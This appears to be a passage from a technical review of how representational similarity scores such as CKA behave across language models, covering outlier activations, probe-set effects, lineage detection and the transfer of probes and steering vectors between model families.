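Real language models often have such units. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with very large activations, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance at the affected layers, a share that takes hundreds of components to reach in models without them. The forum experiment also used Qwen2.5-1.5B, so an outlier may have lowered that model's score of 0.222 with Gemma-2-2B.

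These massive activations affect many layers at once. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traced them to the feed-forward part of the first layer. Residual connections then carry them forward. Changing a model's design may not remove them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small language models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but training recreated the outlier inside that channel, in a fixed unit at the start token.

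Because the outlier tends to occur at the start of a text, its effect depends on how token activations are pooled. With mean pooling over T tokens, an activation of size h at one token adds h/T to the average. If h is 8,000 in every text, it adds 400 to the average of a 20-token text and 200 to that of a 40-token text. The dominant direction then mostly reflects text length, and two models with such an outlier could score high even if their representations have little else in common. A score computed at the last token excludes the first, so only outliers at later tokens matter. Brown and colleagues' token-level comparison includes the first token of every stretch of text, so a massive activation there might have affected their scores for Pythia-2.8B.

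RSA and neighbour overlap have the same weakness because they rely on cosine similarities or distances between vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) removed the one, three or five most influential dimensions from language models' vectors and tested how well the original cosine similarities predicted the new ones. A few "rogue" dimensions dominated the cosine similarities, and Euclidean distances led to similar conclusions.

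This weighting also makes CKA largely insensitive to low-variance directions, as Ding and colleagues found when they deleted principal components from BERT's representations.

A few inputs can dominate a score, just as a few units can. In some image classifiers, a grid of CKA scores between all layers contains a large block of layers that look almost identical. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that these layers share a dominant principal component, and that removing it nearly eliminates the block. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) showed that the block comes entirely from a small set of inputs with very large activations. These images look alike, but the visual feature they share depends on the training seed.

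Seed twins can therefore fail as a positive control. If the dominant direction in one network responds to one set of images and the dominant direction in its twin responds to another, their CKA can be low even if they represent all other images in the same way.

### Tested and untested explanations for Gemma

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about Gemma. It computes effective depth, a measure of residual-stream geometry, for sixteen language models and compares each value with a reference. Only Gemma-3 12B was above its reference. In further tests, the 27B model was also above the reference, and the 4B model was close to it. Under every control for the first token and vector length, the 12B model instead fell far below the reference, so the anomaly depends on the first token, a few very long vectors, or both.

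The study also tested two features of Gemma's design. Gemma 3 normalises the output of each part of a layer before adding it to the residual stream, and normalises the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. Experiments with an untrained 4B model and with small models trained from scratch indicate that these features are not enough to produce the anomaly.

None of these findings measures CKA, but they are consistent with the score of 0.106. If the 12B model has a dominant direction and the 4B model does not, the limit of 1/√D applies to their score. However, Potter and colleagues used the last token, so an outlier confined to the first token could not have directly affected their score. The explanation also requires the 12B model to have outliers at later tokens, which is conjecture. If it is right, and the dominant directions of the 12B and 27B models respond to the same inputs,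 those two models should score higher with each other than either does with the 4B model.

Numerical precision is another possible cause. The 16-bit format fp16 can't hold numbers above 65,504, so a larger activation becomes infinite. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) cites a post by Daniel Han on finding and fixing infinite activations in Gemma 3. Jeong ran all models in fp16 and found Gemma-3 1B unstable. The instability appeared only after the layer used for the analysis, though, so overflow may not explain the model's scores of 0.20.

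Jeong's explanation is that Gemma-3 1B's representation is immature. Anisotropy fell with size across the twelve models (rank correlation −0.88). However, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B are only slightly larger and don't have this problem. Immaturity also can't explain why Gemma-3 12B has an unusual effective depth and Gemma-3 4B doesn't. The low scores of the three Gemma sizes may have different causes.

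The simplest test would be to remove the largest principal component from each Gemma model and compute the scores again. Clipping extreme activations is a common alternative. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) clips activations at the 5th and 95th percentiles in all its experiments and scales each vector to unit length. Scaling helps when a few inputs have very long vectors, but not when one unit dominates every vector. Such steps can also reverse a result, as they did for the BLOOMZ models, so scores are worth reporting with and without them.

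### REEF and its retest

Unrelated models can also score high. Researchers who want to detect copied models have studied this problem closely, because a high score for an unrelated model would amount to a false accusation of copying.

*REEF* treats a CKA of 0.5 or more as a sign that one model derives from another. Its main test compared Llama 2 7B with models derived from it and with unrelated models, including Qwen 1.5, Baichuan 2 and Mistral. On 200 samples from TruthfulQA, the derived models had an average CKA of 0.96 and the unrelated ones 0.24. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.222.

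Tang and colleagues ran the same method on 14 source models and 56 candidates from seven families, again using 200 TruthfulQA samples and layer 18. The 98 related pairs averaged 0.889 and the 672 unrelated pairs averaged 0.728. Every pair, related or unrelated, passed the threshold of 0.5.

The discrepancy may arise partly because every pair in REEF's main test includes Llama 2 7B. If that model is unusual, all its scores with unrelated models will be low. A dominant direction in Llama 2 would account for both of REEF's averages. Derived models would inherit it and score near 1, while unrelated models could score at most 1/√D. This explanation is untested. It also can't be the whole explanation, since REEF found low similarity between InternLM 7B and its successor InternLM2 as well. The models in the retest are also mostly newer and may have more in common.

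The discrepancy matters most for intermediate scores. FuseLLM-7B combines the output distributions of Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. REEF reports scores of 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT, and counts all three as correct identifications. A score of 0.67 looks like a trace of inheritance if unrelated models average 0.24, but is unremarkable if they average 0.73.

Debiasing lowered the scores in the retest but did not separate the groups. All pairs among the seven base models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.46 for their untrained versions. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B scored highest, at 0.798. Tang and colleagues count them as unrelated because neither derives from the other, but they would be an obvious reference pair for a same-family control. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different developers, scored 0.774. If chance is zero,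 that is 97% of the way from chance to the Qwen2.5 score.

Tang and colleagues give one example of the overlap. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruct version. This is weak evidence that unrelated models can outscore relatives, because the "unrelated" model is from an earlier generation of the same Alibaba series. The difference of 0.011 is also small enough that another 200 questions might reverse it. But the example still shows that close relatives can score low. A base model and its instruct version are about as closely related as two models can be, and 0.674 is barely above the average of 0.646 for unrelated pairs.

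Information about a model's origin is still present in its activations. Tang and colleagues developed an alternative called TrFP, which measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. For each input, it records three things at every layer:

- the size of the layer's update relative to the incoming vector
- the change in that relative size since the previous layer
- the distance of the vector from its starting point

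It standardises these values, then compares two models at matching relative depths. Related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. Two models can therefore arrange inputs similarly at a given layer but reach that arrangement in different ways.

### Descendants and independently trained models

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested similarity scores on small models with known ancestry. They trained GPT-2-style networks with about 30 million parameters on simple stories, then made descendants by further training, pruning and quantisation. Most of the unrelated pairs were networks with the same design and data but separate training runs. A few involved distilled students that started from their own random weights.

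CKA separated descendants from unrelated models with an AUC of 0.86, so an unrelated pair outscored a true descendant in about 14% of comparisons. SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation, reached 0.99, and the best weight-based scores reached 1.00. In a companion test with simpler networks, CKA had an AUC of 0.83. That value is doubtful because Thakur and Khoury also report a gap of 8.6 standard deviations between the two groups' averages, which would require an AUC above 0.97.

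SVCCA's success is surprising, since it was the worst of seven scores at separating families in the 35-model vision study. It probably succeeds because it gives small directions as much weight as large ones, among those it keeps. Separately trained networks tend to share their large directions, while a descendant also inherits many small ones. CKA depends mostly on the large directions, so it hardly distinguishes a descendant from a separately trained network that learned the same things.

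High scores for unrelated models are a fault in a lineage test but not necessarily in a study of convergence. If two networks arrived at the same representation independently, a researcher studying the Platonic hypothesis would want them to score as high as a model and its copy. The high scores are a problem for such a study only if they come from something other than similar learning.

### A cross-family pair at 0.978

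In *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, Radwan (2026) compared six language models on 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Radwan averaged the activations over tokens at the middle layer, restricted the comparison to 200 principal directions, and corrected linear CKA using Gröger and colleagues' calibration.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
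|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.927 | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.978 | 0.892 | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 0.965 | 0.877 | 0.972 | | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.907 | 0.834 | 0.894 | 0.904 | |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.926 | 0.844 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 0.856 |

Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B have the highest score, 0.978. The only same-family pair, the two Qwen3 models, scores 0.927 and ranks sixth of 15. If that pair were the reference, five cross-family pairs would have a position above 1.

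The Qwen pair ranks low mainly because Qwen3-8B scores low with every model, although its closest match is its relative. If we estimate how much each model generally agrees with the others, the Qwen pair scores about 0.03 higher than the estimates for its two models predict. But the pair of Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, which have no known connection, also scores about 0.03 higher than predicted, so these scores contain little evidence of a family effect.

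Radwan reports that a single dominant direction accounts for the global similarity among the language models. By the formula above, a CKA of 0.978 would then mean that the two models' dominant directions have a correlation of about 0.99 across the sentences. We could infer little from it about the other directions. Since Radwan used mean pooling, the shared direction might partly reflect sentence length. The permutation null can't rule this out, but comparing only sentences of equal length would test it.

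Radwan's control with random weights doesn't rule it out either. The control compared untrained models with trained ones, and the median score of 0.041 shows that they don't resemble each other. It doesn't measure how similar two untrained models are. Tang and colleagues compared untrained models with each other and got 0.46 on their own inputs.

High scores for unrelated language models are common in other work too. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) found moderate to high linear CKA for most pairs of instruction-tuned models on trivia questions and everyday instructions, and attributed these scores to shared linear structure. Without scores for a same-family pair and an untrained pair on the same inputs, we can't tell how much of that structure is specific to what the models learned.

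### How the probe set raises scores

Agreement about broad categories can dominate CKA, as *Dogs aren’t Cars* argues, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Suppose two networks divide inputs into ten categories in exactly the same way, and the categories account for 30% of each network's variance, spread evenly over nine directions. The other 70% distinguishes individual inputs, covers 500 directions evenly, and has nothing in common between the networks. With enough inputs, the CKA is

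(0.3²/9) / (0.3²/9 + 0.7²/500) ≈ 0.91

Most of the two networks' variance is unrelated, but they score 0.91 because the variance they share is concentrated in a few strong directions. On inputs from a single category, they would score 0.

The study found both halves of this pattern in vision models. When the images covered many categories, the lowest-capacity models aligned most closely. The proposed reason is that these models have little room to represent individual images in their own way, so they rely on the categories that any competent classifier learns. When the images showed only dog breeds, the broad categories were gone and the models' disagreements became visible.

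In a same-family control, two small models may therefore score higher than two large relatives simply because the small models represent less detail. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in Radwan's study, has almost the highest average agreement with the others, which fits this explanation, though one model is weak evidence.

Networks can score moderately high even without having learned their task. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 workshop paper, trained small transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, on five artificial tasks. It used eight seeds and compared scores between architectures with scores between seeds of the same architecture. CKA between architectures stayed moderate even where all the networks performed near chance. That similarity may have come from the structure of the inputs or from simple shortcuts, but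 it could not have come from a shared solution.

On a task with nested brackets in the same paper, a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 between the two kinds of recurrent network but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and recurrent networks. The transformers also did substantially worse across the tasks under the fixed training procedure, so their lower similarity may partly reflect a failure to learn the task rather than a different way of solving it.

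The choice of texts also changes the gap in scores between related and unrelated models in larger language models. In REEF's tests with Llama 2 7B, the gap between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but, for the same models, only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people. Potter and colleagues used four probe sets and found relatively low agreement between similarities measured on WikiText and those measured on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The rank of a pair can therefore change with the probe set. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* studied this problem in vision models.

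A researcher can check why a cross-family pair scores high by scoring the same models on a broad probe set and on several narrow ones. If the pair matches the same-family reference on mixed text but falls well below it on, say, chemistry abstracts alone, the match came largely from both models distinguishing kinds of text in similar ways.

### What a failed control permits

If the same-family pair scores no higher than the cross-family pairs, low cross-family scores are uninformative, because the procedure may be faulty or the control pair may be poorly chosen. This result also doesn't show that unrelated models are as similar as related ones usually are.

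Even when the same-family pair fails as a control, a cross-family score above the permutation null is still evidence of some shared structure, since the null doesn't depend on the reference pair. CKA can also still be useful for other models. We can infer little from the Gemma result about a comparison of Llama and Mistral unless those models have similar outliers.

To find the cause, a researcher can start by comparing each of the two models with a close derivative, such as its own instruct version. If Gemma-3 12B scored near 1 with its derivative but 0.1 with Gemma-3 4B, the procedure could at least detect an inherited representation in that model. The researcher can then report how much of each model's variance lies along its largest principal component, remove that component, and recompute all the scores. It also helps to test the relatives without a similarity score. If classifiers trained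 on one model work on the other with little loss when a linear bridge connects them, the models share structure that the score missed.

A score recovered by removing a dominant direction needs careful interpretation, because that direction may be an important part of the representation. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* interprets its results as evidence that such outliers serve a function. The researcher should apply the same correction to every pair, because correcting only the relatives would raise the reference score and make the cross-family pairs look less alike by comparison. Replacing a failed control pair with one that passes has a similar effect, unless the researcher reports both.

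When two unrelated models score as high as a same-family pair, the comparison gives no evidence that they are less alike than the relatives. Text length, broad categories or a shared outlier could raise both scores, so the tie doesn't establish that the unrelated models have converged. Scoring both pairs again on a narrower probe set, with texts of equal length and the dominant direction removed, would test these explanations. If only the same-family score stays high, the original tie came from one of these coarse features. If both scores stay high, convergence becomes more plausible.

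## Whether shared geometry means shared function

Similarity scores describe how networks arrange their inputs. Many researchers want to know, more practically, whether a tool built for one model will work on another. A same-family pair can serve as a positive control for this question too. If a tool doesn't transfer even between models in the same family, we learn little from its failure to transfer between unrelated ones.

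### Building a linear bridge

The simplest such tool is a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To carry a probe from model A to model B, a researcher can:

1. Run both models on the same general text and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. Fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict A's activations from B's, so that h_A ≈ M·h_B + b. This map is the linear bridge.
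3. Train a probe on A's activations for a labelled task, such as telling sports stories from other news.
4. Run B on new texts from that task, pass its activations through the bridge, and apply A's probe to the result.
5. Compare the accuracy with that of a native probe, which is one trained directly on B.

Researchers often fit the bridge by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. A bridge between networks of width 2,304 and 1,536 has about 3.5 million weights, so it can easily fit chance patterns in the training text.

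The toy networks from the first section show that CKA and probe transfer can disagree in both directions. Networks A and C have a CKA of only 0.47, but doubling C's second unit gives A's first unit, and halving C's first unit gives A's second, so a probe that picks out animals in A works perfectly on C. A network with only A's first unit has a CKA of 0.97 with A, but it gives "cat" and "dog" the same vector, so a probe for size would do no better than guessing.

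A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Steering B with a vector from A requires a bridge from A's activations to B's, the reverse of the bridge used to read B.

### The transfer half of the forum experiment

The forum experiment tested one same-family transfer, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, and one cross-family transfer, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The bridges were fitted on the 10,000 Pile texts and tried on three tasks, each with two possible answers and a stated guessing baseline of 50%.

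| Task | Llama 1B to 3B | Gemma to Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sports or other news | 97% | 71.3% |
| Toxic or harmless statement | 73.9% | 63.6% |
| Positive or negative film review | 66.7% | about 50% |

The native probe on Llama 3B reached 98.6% on news and 86.2% on film reviews. The author concludes that same-family transfer averages over 90% of native accuracy, but this measure is generous, since guessing would already keep 58% of the native accuracy on film reviews. If we first subtract the 50% expected from guessing, the transferred news probe keeps 97% of native performance and the film review probe 46%. The write-up also reports about 75% accuracy on film reviews with one version of the bridge, which would raise the 46% to 69%. Even between models of the same family, transfer therefore loses a good deal of performance on the subtler task.

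The author also fitted bridges on the texts of each task, which should make the test easier. For Gemma and Qwen, however, accuracy on news fell from 71.3% to 50.2%, while the Llama pair had no comparable drop. This suggests a problem with the cross-family bridge, possibly overfitting. If the bridge did overfit, the cross-family results understate what the two models share.

The author then tried a much harder task, predicting the next token. The transferred Llama probe was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the native probe. The transferred Gemma probe was right only 4.9% of the time on Qwen, compared with 75.3% for Qwen's native probe.

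These two results are not comparable. The Llama models share a vocabulary, but Gemma and Qwen don't, so the author limited the cross-family test to the 500 most frequent strings that occur in both vocabularies. The author also reports a ceiling of 10.3%, the rate at which the two models' own predictions match on the same context. The transferred probe's 4.9% accuracy is 7% of Qwen's native accuracy but 48% of this ceiling. If the right answer only has to be among the top five guesses, the probe reaches 18.0%, which is 89% of the corresponding 20.2% ceiling.

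The ceiling of 10.3% agreement is suspiciously low. Gemma's native probe is right 66.8% of the time and Qwen's 75.3%. If the correct string were the same for both models in every context, both probes would be right, and therefore agree, at least 42% of the time. The much lower figure suggests that the correct strings often differ, probably because the models' tokenizers divide the text differently. If so, the test may mostly measure that mismatch. A score of 4.9% may not beat always guessing the most common string, since a comma or "the" can make up several percent of ordinary text.

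Grouping tokens by part of speech reduces the vocabulary problem. The Llama probe then reached 49.3%, slightly above the native 48.5%, and the Gemma probe reached 25 to 30%, below the native 37.8%. The author warns that the probe may do well partly by learning how often nouns and verbs occur.

One pair of each kind is weak evidence for a family effect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probe transfer among six models and found that same-family pairs did only somewhat better than others. The choice of source and target models mattered more, so Llama 3B may be an easy target and Qwen a hard one. The two Llama models also have a common ancestor, so successful transfer between them doesn't show that probes transfer between separately trained models in the same family.

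### Transfer between families in larger models

Probes can transfer between families much better than they did from Gemma to Qwen. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted bridges on 12,800 Wikipedia passages and transferred probes for two concepts, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probes' above-chance AUC in all six directions and for both concepts. Probes transferred both ways between Gemma 3 12B and the other families, even though Gemma 3 12B belongs to the pair with the lowest CKA in Potter and colleagues' study.

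Some of the difference from the forum experiment may come from the measure used. AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, while accuracy also depends on the threshold. If a bridge shifts all of Qwen's scores upwards, the probe may label every review positive and get an accuracy of 50%, while still ranking positive reviews above negative ones. The AUC of the forum author's film review probe would show whether this happened. Model size may also contribute, since Sadeghi and Becker's models are several times larger.

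AUC overstates how well probes transfer when the native probe is almost perfect, because large differences in separation then barely change the AUC. In terms of d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the native performance.

Steering vectors transferred less reliably than probes. Sadeghi and Becker used the difference between a model's average activations for the two classes, such as true and false answers, as a steering vector. They compared transferred vectors with the target model's own at strengths that equally disturbed its predictions on unrelated text. The transferred vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own, and in 11 of 12 cases they kept less of their effect than the probes did. Sadeghi and Becker infer that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, though they note that the bridges may cause part of the loss.

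A same-family pair would help separate these explanations, but their study has none. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial substitute. A probe trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself, although the two models don't share weights. Steering vectors that make a model answer in another language transferred between Gemma-2 2B and 9B for some languages and hardly at all for others. Steering can therefore fail even within a family, so a weak result between families may not be due to the difference in family. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering on different pairs of models.

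They also measured how much a bridge disrupts the rest of the computation. When they passed activations from the 2B Gemma model into the later layers of the 9B model, the 9B model's prediction loss rose by 39%. In the opposite direction, the 2B model's loss rose by 8%. Since models from the same family can show a 39% increase, a similar increase between models from different families is not enough to show that architectural differences caused it.

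Steering vectors sometimes transfer well between model families. Sadeghi and Becker cite two 2025 studies, by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that used affine maps (linear maps with an offset) and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors between models of different sizes and families. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer steering vectors for 300 other words between language models from different families.

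They judged the transferred vector by its side effects. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Over 56 directed pairs, the side effects of the transferred vector had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vector, depending on the layer. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 0.78 to 0.85. These results are consistent with the geometry, since the debiased CKA of the models' word directions averaged 0.78 in late layers.

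### Controls for a transferred tool

A transferred probe can succeed without detecting the concept it was meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe for deception works across model families, but when the texts had matched lengths, the result held for only two of three families. If honest and deceptive prompts differ in length or format, a probe can separate them by that difference alone, and a bridge between models needs to preserve only that difference for the probe to transfer.

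For steering, the equivalent risk is that any large enough push changes the output. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each steering vector with control vectors of the same length: a random vector, a vector at right angles to the steering vector, and a vector from the wrong layer or source model. The steering vector's effect counts as specific only if every control has less than half that effect.

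The target model's own steering vector, called its native vector, is a positive control for testing transferred vectors. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal in which steering vectors transferred between five models won 71.0% of comparisons, native vectors won 68.0%, and a baseline won 65.7%. The difference between transferred and native vectors was not statistically significant. Native steering beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so the test had little room to show a loss from transfer.

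### When geometry and function come apart

In the forum experiment, one pair of models had high CKA and good transfer, while another had low CKA and poor transfer. Across larger sets of models, however, the evidence that CKA predicts transfer is weak.

*Contrastive-Difference CKA Reveals Concept-Specific Structural Alignment Across Language Model Architectures* (Gao, 2026) computes CKA on the differences between activations for contrasting versions of an input, instead of on the activations themselves. This removes much of what the two versions have in common and leaves the part related to one concept. Across six kinds of concept, Gao found only moderate geometric agreement between models but almost perfect functional transfer. The toy networks A and C show the same combination. Gao presents the score as a way to detect unusual architectures, such as Gemma, not to predict transfer accuracy.

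*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared the CKA between vision models with the gap in accuracy between their probes for physical measurements, and found a rank correlation of 0.03 over 28 pairs. The probes on SigLIP 2 and CLIP were closer in accuracy than those on DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, although the first pair had a CKA of 0.412 and the second 0.881. This is weaker evidence of a dissociation between geometry and function than Gao's, because each model had its own probe, and two models can contain equally accurate information without a probe from one working on the other.

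Shared information may also fail to affect the output. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, the converted activation for a question was closest to the target's own activation for that question 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the converted activations into the target as it generated text. With Phi-3-mini as the target, the text matched the right question in 23.3% of 30 trials, and never when the inserted activation came from the wrong question. With Mistral-7B as the target, the text never matched the right question, whichever of the two source models was used.

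A same-model control would help explain the zeros. If inserting Mistral's own activation for a question also has no effect on its text, the problem is the insertion method. If it does have an effect, the conversion must be losing the part of the activation that Mistral uses.

*Convergence Without Understanding* also distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it uses. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' predictions. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. Another explanation is that the same information also exists in directions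 they did not remove. A model also has no obvious need to estimate its chance of success in order to answer.

Similarity also depended strongly on the stage of processing. Mean CKA was 0.875 before the layer at which a correctness probe first beat chance and 0.274 after it. CKA was higher on problems where the two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Plain CKA rises when there are fewer inputs, so differences in the number of problems may explain part of this gap. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high CKA means similar behaviour.

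### Similar models in games

Similarity scores predict some behaviour when models interact. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter and colleagues had 276 pairs of language models play four games that reward cooperation and do four creative tasks together. In one game, a model chooses a secret word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner guesses the word from its first letter and the hint. The other games involve contributing to a common fund, dividing a dollar, and anticipating which number the partner will choose.

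More similar pairs cooperated better. In the word game, the predicted number of correct guesses rose by 66% from the least to the most similar pair. In creative tasks such as writing stories and haiku, more similar pairs produced less novel work, though the effect varied in size and statistical significance. The results persisted after controlling for model size and differences in performance. Similarity in the early layers was the best predictor, which Potter and colleagues attribute to a shared understanding of words.

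The cause could also be something that family members share besides their geometry, such as similar instruction tuning. An association across many models can come entirely from differences between families. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives an example from multilingual models. Across all the models, those with higher CKA tended to transfer tasks between languages slightly better, but the correlations within the four families were 0, −0.1, −0.4 and −0.5. Each family had only five models, so the negative values mean little, but nothing suggests a positive relationship within families.

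Repeating Potter and colleagues' analysis on cross-family pairs alone would show whether similarity still predicts cooperation. This would also exclude the 23 pairs in which a model is paired with itself.

### Nearly equal outputs from different representations

Two models can make almost identical predictions and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove this for models that give each input x a vector f(x) and each possible output y a vector g(y), and then compute

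p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Standard language models compute next-token probabilities this way from their final representation. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors of one of them span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's f into the other's. But this guarantee does not extend to nearly equal probabilities. However small a difference we allow, as measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, some pairs of models stay within it and have representations that no linear map can match.

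A small version of their construction has four labels in two dimensions. In one model, the output vectors point in four directions around a circle, in the order cat, dog, car, truck. In the other, the order is cat, car, dog, truck. Each input's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the output vector for its correct label.

If the output vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability above 99.99%, and the divergence between them is about 0.00045. Increasing the length to 20, with the input vectors unchanged, reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004. A straight line separates the animals from the vehicles in the first model, but in the second, cat lies opposite dog and car lies opposite truck, so no line can separate the two groups and a linear probe for animals can't work. The plain CKA of the two models on these four inputs is 0.5, below the chance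 level of 0.67.

The example works because both models are almost certain of their answers, so it hardly matters how they rank the wrong ones. Language models often spread probability over many tokens, which probably leaves less room for such rearrangements. Still, the problem occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues found that some image classifiers with similarly good performance had substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance that accounts for how the log-probabilities of all outputs vary, including unlikely ones, and prove that a small value implies similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

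For a same-family control, this means that similar benchmark results, or even similar top predictions, can't establish that two relatives are alike inside.

### What a functional control adds

A transfer test can reveal similarities between same-family models that CKA does not detect, but it can also fail when CKA is high. It may fail because the map between the models' representations is poor, or because the task depends on low-variance directions that contribute little to CKA.

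The same-family result can also serve as an upper reference point for transfer, as it does for CKA. With guessing at 50%, Gemma to Qwen gets 0.45 of the way from chance to the Llama result on news and 0.57 on toxicity, but stays near 0 on film reviews. By maximum CKA, the same pair was at 0.24. The transfer figures are rough because Qwen and Llama 3B may differ in how well their native probes do. Expressing each result as a share of the target's native performance before comparing the pairs would be better. But the figures vary so much by task that no single number can describe how much of one model's function carries over to another.

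The choice of tasks therefore matters as much as the choice of related models. A probe can recognise sports news from words such as "match" and "season", so it may transfer through any mapping between models that preserves word identity. A researcher who wants to transfer a deception detector needs to show that a comparably subtle probe transfers between related models, on texts matched for length and wording. If the aim is to change behaviour, the control also has to include steering, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.
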